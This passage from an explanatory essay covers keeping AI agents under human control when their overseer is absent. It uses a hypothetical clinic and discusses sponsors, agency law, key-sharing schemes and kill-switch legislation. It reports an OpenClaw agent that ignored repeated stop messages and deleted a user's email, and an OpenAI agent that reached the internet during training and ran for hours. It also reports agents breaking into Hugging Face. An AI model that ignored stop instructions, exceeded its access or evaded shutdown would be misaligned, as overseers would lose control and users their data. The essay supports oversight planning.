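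An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, called co-sponsors when there is more than one. According to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, co-sponsors can stop the agent but not restart it. This is sensible for an emergency, because a worried co-sponsor can stop the agent without gaining control of it.

A group can also be a sponsor. According to Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026), Agent ID has, since its full release, accepted only Microsoft 365 groups and groups with dynamic membership, which a rule keeps up to date. A group of all current pharmacists works much like FEMA's list of positions. But the members all have the same rights and are not ranked, so each may assume that a colleague is watching the agent.

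Microsoft's accounts of what happens when a sponsor leaves are hard to reconcile. *Manage agent identities in your organization* and *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* both describe an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager. Yet Microsoft also offers "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task that an administrator must add to a workflow, a sequence of steps that runs when somebody changes jobs or leaves. An earlier Microsoft page listed only two such tasks, which emailed the manager and the co-sponsors.

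Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* largely resolves the conflict. Without a workflow, a departing sponsor's agents "silently transfer" to the manager, and nobody receives an alert. Most likely, then, the transfer is now automatic when a sponsor leaves the organisation, but notification needs a workflow. The transfer task would then matter mainly for sponsors who change jobs within the organisation, a case Microsoft's descriptions of the automatic rule don't cover. A company that depends on this should set up all three tasks and test them with a dummy employee.

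A manager who inherits an agent silently is, like Hicks, responsible for it without being told. The manager may also know nothing about the agent. A founder who sponsors the company's agents has no manager to inherit them.

The automatic transfer also doesn't cover sudden illness, because it depends on the organisation recording that the sponsor has left. A sponsor in a coma is still an employee, and one who has died may remain in the directory until somebody updates it. A co-sponsor can act without waiting for that record, so in a sudden absence a second sponsor who knows the agent is more useful than the transfer to a manager.

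Microsoft is testing policies that can require a minimum number of sponsors and periodically ask them to confirm the agent, with a grace period before enforcement. A minimum of two would have exposed the clinic's problem on the first day, though the clinic could satisfy the rule by adding a receptionist who has never opened the system. Microsoft is also testing a policy that warns owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables it after 90 and deletes it after 455. This is useful for forgotten agents, but the clinic's agent would never trigger it because it places 40 orders a day whether or not its overseer is alive.

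### Authority after death

In law, an agent is normally a person who acts for another, the principal, and can make binding agreements on the principal's behalf. A company's buyer can be one. The agent's authority comes from the principal's consent, so it normally ends if the principal dies or loses the mental capacity to consent. The older rule ended it at the moment of death, but under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, it ends when the agent has notice of the death or incapacity.

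The main exception is a durable power of attorney, which gives someone authority that continues if the principal becomes incapacitated. Many US states now treat a power of attorney as durable by default. England has a similar document, the lasting power of attorney, which must be registered before use. Both end when the principal dies. The executor of the will then takes charge, but may need weeks or months to get a court's confirmation.

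A sole trader who runs an AI agent should therefore have both a power of attorney and a will, and each should cover the agent. These documents would still leave a gap just after death, when the attorney has lost authority and the executor may not yet be able to prove theirs.

These rules were made for human agents, and it is unsettled how they apply to software. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, so the programs cannot be principals or agents. The Restatement limits this to programs "at present", and Powell argues that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons for the purposes of agency law.

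Under the Restatement, an AI agent has no authority of its own to lose when its user dies. Suppose a sole trader dies on Monday and the agent orders $3,000 of stock on Tuesday. The executor could argue that a dead person can't make a contract. The supplier could reply that the trader deliberately set up a tool to buy things unattended, so the estate should pay for the stock. Many US states have a law that lets electronic agents form contracts without anyone reviewing them, but that law has no specific rule for a user who has died.

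Treating the software as a legal agent would raise a different problem. If its authority ended on notice of the death, a court would have to decide whether a condolence email in an inbox the software reads counts as notice. The software might have processed the email without connecting it to the orders, or might have had no instructions for handling such news.

A company avoids much of this because it is the principal and doesn't die with its officers. If the clinic is a company, its overseer's death ends her own authority, but the clinic's contracts and other employees' authority continue. The sole trader could get the same protection by forming a company to run the agent. When the trader died, the company would still own the stock and owe the supplier, and the trader's shares would pass to the heirs.

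Incorporation doesn't ensure that someone can act for the company, though. If the only director is also the only shareholder and dies, there may be nobody to give the bank instructions. Britain's standard articles for private companies let the dead shareholder's personal representatives appoint a new director. An AI agent couldn't fill the vacancy in Delaware, where directors must be natural persons.

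In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AIs. Every action would need a digital certificate linking it to the company and so to its human owners. If ownership passed to heirs as shares do, somebody would always be legally connected to the AI. But an heir might be a child or might not know that the company existed, while the AI manager would still hold a working certificate. The proposal makes it easier to find a responsible person, but it doesn't ensure that they are paying attention.

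Powell also discusses a more extreme idea from the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which software controls a limited liability company that has no human members. Such a company could outlive everyone who set it up. This seems worse for oversight than an authority that lapses, because nothing would force anyone to appoint a successor.

### Two people in charge

Hicks was in charge and didn't know it. An overseer may also make the opposite mistake, recovering and resuming work without knowing that someone has replaced her. Suppose the pharmacist approves a $2,000 vaccine request, and an hour later the overseer wakes up in hospital, sees a similar request on her phone and approves it too. The clinic would end up with twice as much vaccine as it can store.

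A group of computers can also end up with two leaders if its leader goes silent, the others choose a new one, and the old leader comes back. In Raft, a widely used method that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, the computers number each leader's term. To win a term, a candidate needs votes from a majority, and each computer votes only once per term. Two candidates can't both win the same term because, in a group of five for example, each would need three votes and only five can be cast.

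Every message carries its sender's term number. Once a computer has seen term 8, it rejects instructions from the leader of term 7. The old leader may keep acting as leader for a while, but it can't get a majority to accept its changes, and it steps down when it receives the higher number.

The clinic could do the same with its payment system. The overseer starts in term 7. When the pharmacist accepts the role, the payment system moves to term 8. From then on, it rejects approvals from term 7 and notifies the overseer that the pharmacist has taken over. When the overseer returns, she gets term 9 rather than term 7, so the system will still reject any approval that her phone sent during her illness but delivered late.

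The payment system has to record the new term before the pharmacist starts work. If it recorded term 8 only when it received her first approval, it would accept the overseer's approvals until then. The simplest rule for orders that the overseer approved before the change is to let them go ahead unless the pharmacist cancels them, but after a declaration of unfitness she should review each one first.

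Both the overseer and her successor should be able to stop the agent, regardless of which of them is currently in charge, because the overseer may have noticed something that her successor has missed. Only the person currently in charge should be able to restart it.

People can bypass the numbers more easily than computers can. The overseer could phone the supplier from her hospital bed, and the supplier's staff would probably take the order because they recognize her voice, so the clinic should tell its suppliers about the change too.

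Term numbers also can't show whether a successor is genuine. Raft assumes that computers may crash but will not send false messages. A thief who tricked the clinic into opening term 8 would have the highest number, and the payment system would reject the real overseer.

### The helper who took over xz

A false successor can sometimes take over without stealing anything. The xz software compresses files on most computers that run the Linux operating system. For years one man in Finland, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone and without pay.

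In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful improvements to xz. The following spring, other accounts with little or no history in the project complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow. One said that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. In June 2022 Collin replied that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby. He added that Tan had been helping him and might take on a larger role.

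The pressure continued, and later that month he described Tan as practically a co-maintainer. By the end of 2022 Tan could add code directly and shared the project's contact address with him. Tan first published a release in March 2023, about 17 months after sending the first patch. A year later, a Microsoft engineer discovered that Tan's latest releases contained a backdoor into other people's computers. Tan's name was probably an alias, and many people who have studied the emails suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation.

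Collin did much of what a careful overseer should do. He gave his successor, Tan, a long trial, judged the work by its quality and handed over powers gradually. This was good evidence that Tan could do the job, but weak evidence of who Tan was or what Tan wanted. A longer trial might not have helped, because someone willing to do 17 months of honest work might also have done 30 months.

The only candidate to succeed Collin volunteered when Collin was tired and strangers were telling him to step aside. An organisation can avoid this by choosing successors while its overseer is well, from people who are known outside the project. If the clinic's overseer is exhausted and a friendly freelancer offers by email to take over the agent, she should be able to say that the pharmacist is next and that she has no authority to change the list of successors. She should be especially careful if suppliers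 she has never met start complaining about slow approvals in the same month. With AI, an impostor can now produce both the useful work and the complaints with much less time and effort.

This advice is less useful to somebody like Collin, who had no employer and no pharmacist. Only strangers were offering to help, and most strangers who volunteer for free software projects are honest. He could have given Tan a narrower role for longer, for example by accepting patches while keeping the right to publish releases, but that would have left him with more of the work he was trying to escape.

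Collin kept sole access to the project's main website and its original code store, while Tan controlled the parts hosted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When the attack came to light, Collin could therefore publish warnings and start cleaning up without Tan's cooperation. The clinic's overseer has kept all access, including the only administrator login, so even a genuine successor would be unable to switch the agent off.

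## Making sure someone else can shut the system down

Without access to the agent, neither the clinic's owner nor a properly appointed successor can use their authority to stop it.

### A stop order that the agent ignored

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, connected the OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, a step called compaction. The condensed version left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email.

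Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts, including a screenshot of four messages she sent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. The first asked what the agent was doing, and the last said "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept deleting, so she ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted it. She had to end the agent from that machine, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

Yue was watching the agent, could see what it was doing wrong, and had the authority to stop it, but from her phone she could only send it messages. Those messages joined the same stream of text as the rest of its work, so they could help only if the agent read them and complied. Ending the program on the Mac did not depend on the agent's cooperation. If she had been on a train, someone at her home would have had to do it, and that person would have needed to know which machine to go to and how to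 log in.

Google lets people withdraw an application's access to their account from any browser, which would probably have cut the agent off from her email while it was still running. Few people would think of that in three minutes of panic, so an organisation should write down such methods beforehand.

Newer models are probably less likely to lose an instruction like Yue's. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews everything an agent has done in a session and can pause the session and alert the user. If the only overseer is asleep, the pause is more useful than the alert, which nobody will read until morning.

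### The exchange whose founder held the keys

Gerald Cotten ran QuadrigaCX, a large Canadian cryptocurrency exchange, mostly from an encrypted laptop. He died in December 2018. According to his widow, Jennifer Robertson, nobody else had the passwords to the cold wallets, the offline stores where the exchange was thought to keep most of its customers' cryptocurrency. Robertson had authority over his estate, and a court appointed the accountants Ernst & Young to monitor the company, but neither could open the wallets. The exchange went on accepting deposits for weeks after his death. In February 2019 it accidentally sent another 103 bitcoins, worth about C$470,000, to wallets it could not open.

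Most of the money at QuadrigaCX was gone before Cotten died, though people often cite the case as a warning about lone key holders. The Ontario Securities Commission concluded in 2020 that he had committed fraud by opening accounts under false names, crediting them with money that did not exist, and using it to trade against his customers. Most of the cold wallets that Ernst & Young identified had been empty since April 2018. Customers lost at least C$169 million, and the commission attributed about C$115 million of that to the fraudulent trading. The 103 bitcoins, the clearest case of money lost because no one had the key, come to about 0.3% of customers' total losses.

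A second key holder would therefore have saved little in January 2019, but might have saved a great deal by looking inside the wallets two years earlier. When only one person has access, they can hide mistakes and theft, and their death can lock everyone else out. The clinic's overseer could also conceal months of careless approvals, because nobody else can log in and read them.

### Two and a half hours

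Even a large company with staff on duty can be slow to stop an agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet during a training run that should have had no access to it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The company expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

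The agent therefore had access for roughly 2 hours 42 minutes, about nine-tenths of it after a person had acknowledged the problem. No customers were relying on the training run, so stopping it early would have affected only OpenAI. The employee may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, or may have had to find somebody with the right to end the run. A fast alert and an attentive person were not enough. Anyone who relies on an automatic stop should also have a second alarm that sounds if the agent is still running a minute after the stop is triggered.

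The clinic's agent places about four orders in two and a half hours, so the clinic could tolerate a delay that long. But the delay it faces now would last until somebody found a way into the overseer's account, which the clinic could not tolerate.

### Access for a second person

The clinic could appoint a second administrator. If it does not want a colleague to have full powers every day, it could do as many organisations do and keep an emergency account, a separate login with full powers that nobody uses in normal times. Microsoft advises customers of its login system to keep at least two such accounts, avoid tying them to any one employee's devices, raise an alarm whenever somebody signs in with one, and test them at least every 90 days.

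A small business can do something similar by keeping the overseer's password in a sealed envelope in a safe. This is cheap and works when the network is down, but it fails if she changes her password without updating the envelope, or if the login also requires a code from her phone and the phone is lost or out of reach. The envelope should also contain a hardware security key, a small device that can replace the phone, and somebody should test the login with the envelope's contents every few months and then reseal it.

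Both methods give whoever opens the envelope complete control of the agent, which is far more than most absences require. The clinic could issue a stop-only credential, which can suspend the agent but cannot restart it, approve an order or change a limit. The co-sponsors in Microsoft's agent system have roughly this power. A thief could use a stop-only credential to cause a nuisance but not to buy anything, so the clinic can safely give them to several people.

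### Stopping the agent from outside

If nobody can log in, somebody can still cut off a service that the agent needs.

| Route | Who can use it | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosting company suspends the server | The hosting account's holder | The agent itself | Orders it has already placed, and copies running elsewhere |
| The AI company cancels the agent's access to its model | That account's holder | Any new decisions by the agent | Simple scripts that the agent has already scheduled |
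| The bank freezes the agent's card | The clinic's owner | Purchases by card | Purchases on credit, emails, changes to records |
| Suppliers refuse the agent's orders | The owner, by phone | Orders to those suppliers | Everything else |
| Somebody unplugs the network cable | Anyone in the building, if the agent runs there | Contact with the outside world | Work on local files, including deleting them |

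The clinic's best option today is probably to call the bank. The owner can usually have a business card frozen within minutes, without the overseer's password. But the clinic also buys on credit, so the owner would have to ring the suppliers too.

The hosting company can stop more, but it will want proof of who is calling, since otherwise anyone could sabotage a system by requesting a shutdown. It will deal only with the account holder, who at a small firm is often the employee who signed up. The clinic should therefore open these accounts in its own name and register a second contact on each. Whoever calls should ask the company to suspend the server and keep its contents, because the clinic will need the records to find out what went wrong.

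The largest models are harder to stop from outside. Stan, citing reporting by Bloomberg, explains that they run in data centres around the world, which engineers build to avoid single points of failure, and that a developer may not control all of those data centres. A design that keeps a service running through accidents also makes it harder to shut down on purpose. The clinic's agent is small enough to run on one rented server, which makes it easier to shut down.

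### Splitting a password

An emergency account has full powers, so the clinic may want to require two people to open it together. In a k-of-n scheme, any $k$ of $n$ people can perform an action. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret, such as a password, so that any $k$ of $n$ people can recover it.

Suppose the secret is the number 42 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The clinic picks a random slope, say 5, and draws a straight line that starts at 42:

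$$f(x) = 42 + 5x$$

The overseer receives the line's height at $x=1$, which is 47. The pharmacist gets 52, the height at $x=2$, and the reception manager gets 57, the height at $x=3$. If the overseer dies, the other two compare their numbers and see that the line rises by 5 each step. They subtract two steps from 52 to get 42, the height at $x=0$. The pharmacist can't do this alone, because lines of every slope pass through her point, and each has a different height at $x=0$.

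To require three people to agree, the clinic uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a scheme that needs $k$ people uses a polynomial of degree $k-1$. Real versions also replace each number with its remainder after division by a large prime. Without that step, a share can reveal something about the secret. For example, anyone who knew that the slope was a positive whole number could tell from 47 that the secret was at most 46. With remainders, $k-1$ people who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret.

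The protection ends once people combine their shares, because the computer they use then holds the whole password and somebody could copy it. The clinic should therefore change the password and issue new shares after every use. Changing the password for any other reason also makes the old shares useless, just as it would a copy kept in a sealed envelope. If somebody types in a wrong number, the basic scheme produces a wrong password and does not show whose share was bad.

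For ordinary decisions, the payment system can count approvals from separate logins, without a shared password. Secret sharing is more useful for an emergency account that must work when the payment system is down or its administrator is dead.

### The keys to the internet's root zone

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, runs one of the best-documented k-of-n schemes. Computers use the root zone, the top directory of the naming system, to find out where to look up addresses ending in .com, .org and so on. Digital signatures let them check that nobody has tampered with it. ICANN keeps the master signing key in secure devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, it holds a public "key ceremony" at one of the sites to produce the signatures needed for the following quarter.

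Seven volunteers from outside ICANN serve each site. Each has the key to a safe-deposit box containing a smart card, and the signing device works only with cards from three of the seven. Another seven people hold cards for the encrypted backup of the master key, and ICANN would need five of them to restore the key if it lost its devices at both sites. The higher threshold makes sense because restoring a backup is rare, and an impostor who managed it would gain the master key itself.

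Three volunteers still can't act without ICANN's staff, who have to open the doors and safes. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony for several days. By April the pandemic had stopped most volunteers from travelling. Some sent their safe-deposit keys to the staff and watched by video, which temporarily weakened the separation between the two groups. The April ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to meet again soon.

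ICANN can run its scheme this way because it schedules each ceremony months ahead. Somebody who needs to stop an AI agent can't wait for three people to fly to Virginia. The scheme is a much better model for restarting an agent, or for giving it more power, than for stopping one.

### The arithmetic of k-of-n

Suppose each person on a list can be reached in time with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least $k$ of the $n$ people is

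$$P = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $i$ people are reachable, and $\binom{n}{i}$ counts the groups of that size. With three people and $p = 0.7$, there are three ways for exactly two to be reachable and one way for all three, so the chance that at least two are reachable is $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 + 0.7^3 = 0.784$.

The same formula gives the risk of misuse if $p$ is instead the chance that a person is compromised, meaning a thief has their login, someone is coercing them, or they have become dishonest. The last column assumes a 2% chance for each person.

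| Scheme | Enough people reachable | Enough people compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 70% | 2% |
| 1-of-3 | 97.3% | 5.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 78.4% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 83.7% | 0.008% |
| 3-of-7 | 97.1% | 0.026% |

Compared with the clinic's present 1-of-1 arrangement, a 2-of-3 scheme would have a better chance of reaching enough people and about one-seventeenth of the risk of misuse. ICANN's 3-of-7 threshold does better still on both measures, but the clinic would struggle to find seven suitable people.

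Choosing between 1-of-3 and 2-of-3 is harder. Requiring a second person cuts the risk of misuse to about a fiftieth, but raises the chance that nobody can act from 2.7% to 21.6%. Both columns also assume that each person's failures are independent, which isn't true if everyone on the list catches the same flu or falls for the same phishing email.

A list also becomes less reliable when someone leaves it. If the overseer dies and nobody replaces her, a 2-of-3 rule becomes 2-of-2, and the chance of reaching both people is 49%. If either person could stop the agent alone, the chance of reaching at least one of them would still be 91%.

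### One to stop, several to restart

The clinic can set a different threshold for each action. The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to act wrongly or to fail to act in time.

Suppose that the clinic has to stop a faulty agent once a year, and that whenever it can't reach enough people, the agent wastes another $4,000. A hostile stop costs $300 in staff time. Also once a year, the clinic has a good reason to restart the agent or raise its limits, and failing to reach enough people costs $300 in delay. But a thief who could restart a faulty agent or raise its limits would cost the clinic $100,000. If the 2% chance of compromise applies to each person each year, the expected yearly costs are roughly:

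| Action | One of three is enough | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the agent | $126 | $864 |
| Restarting it or widening its powers | $5,900 | $183 |

The $126, for example, is 2.7% of $4,000 plus 5.9% of $300. These amounts are invented, but the gaps are wide enough that they would remain even if the amounts were far off. The gaps support a rule that anyone on the list may stop the agent, but at least two people on the list, not counting the agent, must agree to restart it, raise its limits, add a supplier or change the list itself. Whoever is in charge at the time gives the order to restart, and somebody else on the list confirms it.

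OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after the September incident and set similarly strict conditions for restarting. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), the company would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and after further red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. It abandoned the model involved in the incident.

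### Needless and hostile stops

If one person can stop the agent alone, someone nervous will sometimes do it needlessly. The reception manager might mistake September's flu vaccine order for an error and stop the agent. If each of three people did this once a year, the clinic would lose about $900. It should accept that loss without reprimanding anyone, because someone reprimanded for a needless stop may hesitate before a necessary one.

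A hostile stop is more worrying. Suppose a thief uses the pharmacist's stop-only credential to halt the agent on a Friday night. The clinic has six days of supplies and a 78.4% chance each day of reaching two of the three people. If each day were independent, the chance of failing to reach two of them six days in a row would be $0.216^6$, or about one in 10,000. The true figure is higher, because somebody who is ill on Monday is often still ill on Tuesday. Even if that happened, the owner could ring a supplier and order dressings.

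A persistent thief could stop the agent again after every restart. Requiring two people for a stop would solve this but make real emergencies more dangerous. It would be better to cancel the credential after a second unexplained stop and hand the pharmacist a new one in person.

The rule fails for some agents. With the same figures, two people should have to agree to a stop if a hostile one would cost more than about $13,000. A hostile stop of an agent that screens a bank's payments for fraud would easily cost more than that. The bank could require two people to agree, or it could make stopping cheaper by having an older, simpler fraud filter take over automatically. If that backup is good enough, one person can safely be allowed to stop the agent alone.

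### Who would hold a national switch

American politicians proposed several shutdown rules in 2026, all for much larger systems than the clinic's. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

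The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents under the bill include an AI system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, escaping its operator's control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

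The bill sets a default outcome if the official is absent, but only at the appeal stage. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force while the request is pending. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails.

The bill doesn't name anyone to issue the order if the Secretary is unavailable. Existing law partly fills that gap by letting the deputy secretary, and then the department's under secretary for management, act for an absent Secretary. But the Secretary must also act through "the Director", presumably the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If each of the four were reachable 70% of the time, all four would be available only 24% of the time. One equally reachable stand-in for each would raise that to 69%. The real chances are surely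 better, because senior officials have staff on duty day and night. The two officials who must be consulted also don't have to agree to the order.

Involving several people in a national stop is reasonable, because hospitals and banks may depend on the system and a mistaken order could do great harm. But lifting the order takes fewer people, since the Secretary can grant an appeal through the Director without consulting anyone else. It would be safer to require more people to lift an order than to issue one. The company can still stop its own system without waiting for the government, but the bill sets no minimum number of employees who must be able to do so. Unless the department's rules added one, a company could comply with a single engineer who knew the procedure.

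Some of the most alarming incidents would also fall outside the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. That would exempt the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test of an unreleased model, and probably the September training run.

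Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but President Trump said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

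Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require developers of advanced AI to install a switch but let them decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast route that any senator can block. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The day before Kennedy's attempt, Stanciuc (2026) had found no timetable for a vote on this or two other Senate AI bills, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

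Kennedy's approach would not depend on a cabinet secretary being available, but the switch would be only as reliable as the company's on-call staff. Paul's worry about scope is fair, although a hospital needs to be able to switch off its prescription software whether or not a law requires it.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that the order gives the work to the state's Government Operations Agency. Stan adds that officials are to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and check regularly that it works. Regular checks would be a real improvement, since OpenAI didn't know its automatic stop was faulty until it needed one.

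So far, California has no emergency shutoff for AI. Five days after the order, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four expert advisers and described an emergency shutoff as one of the proposals under consideration. Newsom's term ends in January 2027. His order will remain in force unless the next governor revokes it, but the work will depend on that governor, who may have other priorities.

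None of these proposals would require the clinic to do anything, but a national order could still affect it. If the government shut down the model that the clinic's agent runs on, the agent would stop making decisions at once, and the developer would have to warn its users only "to the extent practicable". If this happened while the overseer was away, the pharmacist, who has never seen a normal week's orders, would have about six days to start placing them by hand.

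## Giving the successor the knowledge to take over

The clinic's owner can give the pharmacist authority in a minute and access in an hour, but the overseer needs months to pass on the knowledge and has to be available during that time.

### Planning for the loss of a key person

Companies that plan for the loss of key people usually start with a list of tasks. For each task, a manager works out how many employees could do it tomorrow and how long the company could manage without it. If only one person can do an urgent task, the plan has to cover that person, whatever their rank. At the clinic, this method identifies the overseer rather than the owner, who is at the top of the organisation chart.

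A succession plan then names who will take over and what they need to learn first. The most direct way to teach them is cross-training, where a second employee regularly does the work while the first is still there to answer questions. Suppose the pharmacist oversees the agent for one ordinary day a month. In a year she would see about 480 orders, but only about 12 above $500. One of her days should fall in September so that she sees the year's big flu vaccine order.

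### What insurance can and can't replace

Many companies also buy key-person insurance, which is life insurance on an employee that pays out to the company. Some policies also pay if illness or injury stops the person from working. Companies often set the amount by estimating the profit they would lose, or the cost of finding and training a replacement.

Suppose the clinic has a $250,000 life insurance policy on the overseer, she dies, and the insurer pays 30 days later. She capped the agent at $4,000 a day, so it could have spent $120,000 by then if nothing had stopped it. The payout would cover that bill and the fees of a consultant to fix the resulting problems, but the clinic still wouldn't have her password or know why she set the cap at that amount. The policy would also pay nothing if she resigned, which is probably more likely than her dying.

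Insurers can improve control through the conditions they set. According to the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion No. 2024-209* (2024), most legal malpractice insurers now require lawyers in solo or small practices to arrange for someone to close the office if they die or become disabled. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover the clinic until a second person had logged in and stopped the agent in a test, which would help the clinic more than the payout would.

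### Professionals who work alone

A lawyer who practices alone has much the same problem as the overseer. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct, which most states adapt. Under a comment to Model Rule 1.3, the duty of diligence "may require" a sole practitioner to have a plan naming another competent lawyer. If the practitioner dies or becomes disabled, that lawyer would review the client files, notify each client, and decide whether anything needs immediate protection, according to the text in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.3 Diligence*. If there is no plan, the Association's disciplinary rules provide for a court to appoint somebody to do this.

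A lawyer's stand-in has a short list of duties, which doesn't include winning the cases. A stand-in overseer could have a similar list for the first day: look through the agent's open orders, tell the suppliers who is in charge, and decide whether to stop the agent. The pharmacist could learn to do this in an afternoon, long before she could run the agent well.

The California opinion includes an invented case much like the clinic's. A lawyer who works alone spends over a month in hospital, and nobody else can open their calendar, email, client files or bank accounts. They miss court appearances, a settlement offer lapses, and clients can't get money the lawyer is holding for them. The State Bar's committee concluded that the lawyer had breached several duties by not planning ahead. It suggested giving a trusted person emergency access, or leaving a list of passwords for a relative to pass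 to another lawyer.

Access would have saved the court dates, which were in the calendar, but it would have helped less with knowledge the lawyer had not written down. Michigan's rule deals better with unwritten knowledge. According to the State Bar of Michigan, every lawyer in private practice, including those in large firms, must name two people: an interim administrator, who has the authority and must be a lawyer or law firm, and a "person with knowledge", such as the lawyer's assistant, who knows how the practice works. The administrator must accept the role before the nomination counts. A lawyer who finds nobody joins a State Bar scheme that costs $60 a year and finds an administrator if one is needed. Michigan's Supreme Court adopted the rule in June 2022, and it took effect with licence renewals in September 2023, as Chandler explained in the Michigan Bar Journal.

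The clinic could divide the roles the same way, giving the pharmacist the authority and relying on the storekeeper who unpacks the deliveries for knowledge. The storekeeper may never have seen the agent's settings but would know at once that the clinic doesn't use 2,000 syringes in a month.

Financial advisers in the US have a similar rule. NASAA, the association of North American state securities regulators, adopted NASAA's *Model Rule on Business Continuity and Succession Planning* (2015) for states to use if they wished. It required advisers to have a written plan covering five things:

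- the protection and recovery of records
- other ways to reach customers, staff and regulators
- a new office if they lost the old one
- qualified people to take over the duties of key staff who die or are unavailable
- any other steps that would limit disruption and harm to clients

The guidance published with the rule warns that an adviser's unwritten knowledge of a client's goals is lost with the adviser. It recommends spreading knowledge among staff and suggests that they talk through an emergency once a year as an exercise. It also notes that a spouse or accountant can carry out the plan but can't give paid investment advice unless they are registered or exempt. A clinic could similarly let an untrained successor stop the agent but not approve its large orders.

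This rule is no longer NASAA's current model. A broader one replaced it, as NASAA (2020) announced, and it still covers continuity and succession.

The clinic needs everything these rules require, but its successor has to act sooner than an absent lawyer's would, because the agent keeps creating new work and the lawyer's files do not.

### Bosses in hospital and founders who died

In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) measured what a company loses when its leader is suddenly absent. They matched hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, and compared each firm's results while its chief executive was in hospital with its results under the same person at other times. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of the average level. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the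 effect.

Stress from poor business results might have caused some of the illnesses. The researchers repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress. They then repeated it using only the deadliest diseases, since nobody delays treatment for those until business is slow. The findings held both times. The effects were large in family firms and firms without a board, where power is concentrated. Of the firms studied, these are the most similar to a system with a lone overseer.

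We can infer little about oversight from the size of the loss, because a chief executive mostly makes decisions, while an overseer mostly catches mistakes. The study's figures on absence are more useful. Employees with no hospital stay missed an average of seven days of work a year, but those who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39. The clinic should therefore plan for its overseer to be away for weeks if she is in hospital for five days. The agent's fourteen-day limit on unsupervised buying would probably run out before she came back.

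Founders' deaths have larger effects. In an early version of *Do entrepreneurs matter*, Becker and Hvide paired each of 341 young Norwegian companies whose majority owner had died with a similar company whose founder was alive. Two years after the death, survival was 20% lower. Over four years, the companies lost an average of 60% of their sales and 17% of their jobs. They had started with about two employees on average, and most showed no sign of recovery after four years, according to the University of Warwick.

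*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, the published version by Becker and Hvide, covers nearly 1,500 deaths. The deaths were among founders of 73,000 firms, counting only founders who had owned at least 10% at the start, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* Larger startups again lost about 60% of their sales, while for small ones the damage came mostly through closures.

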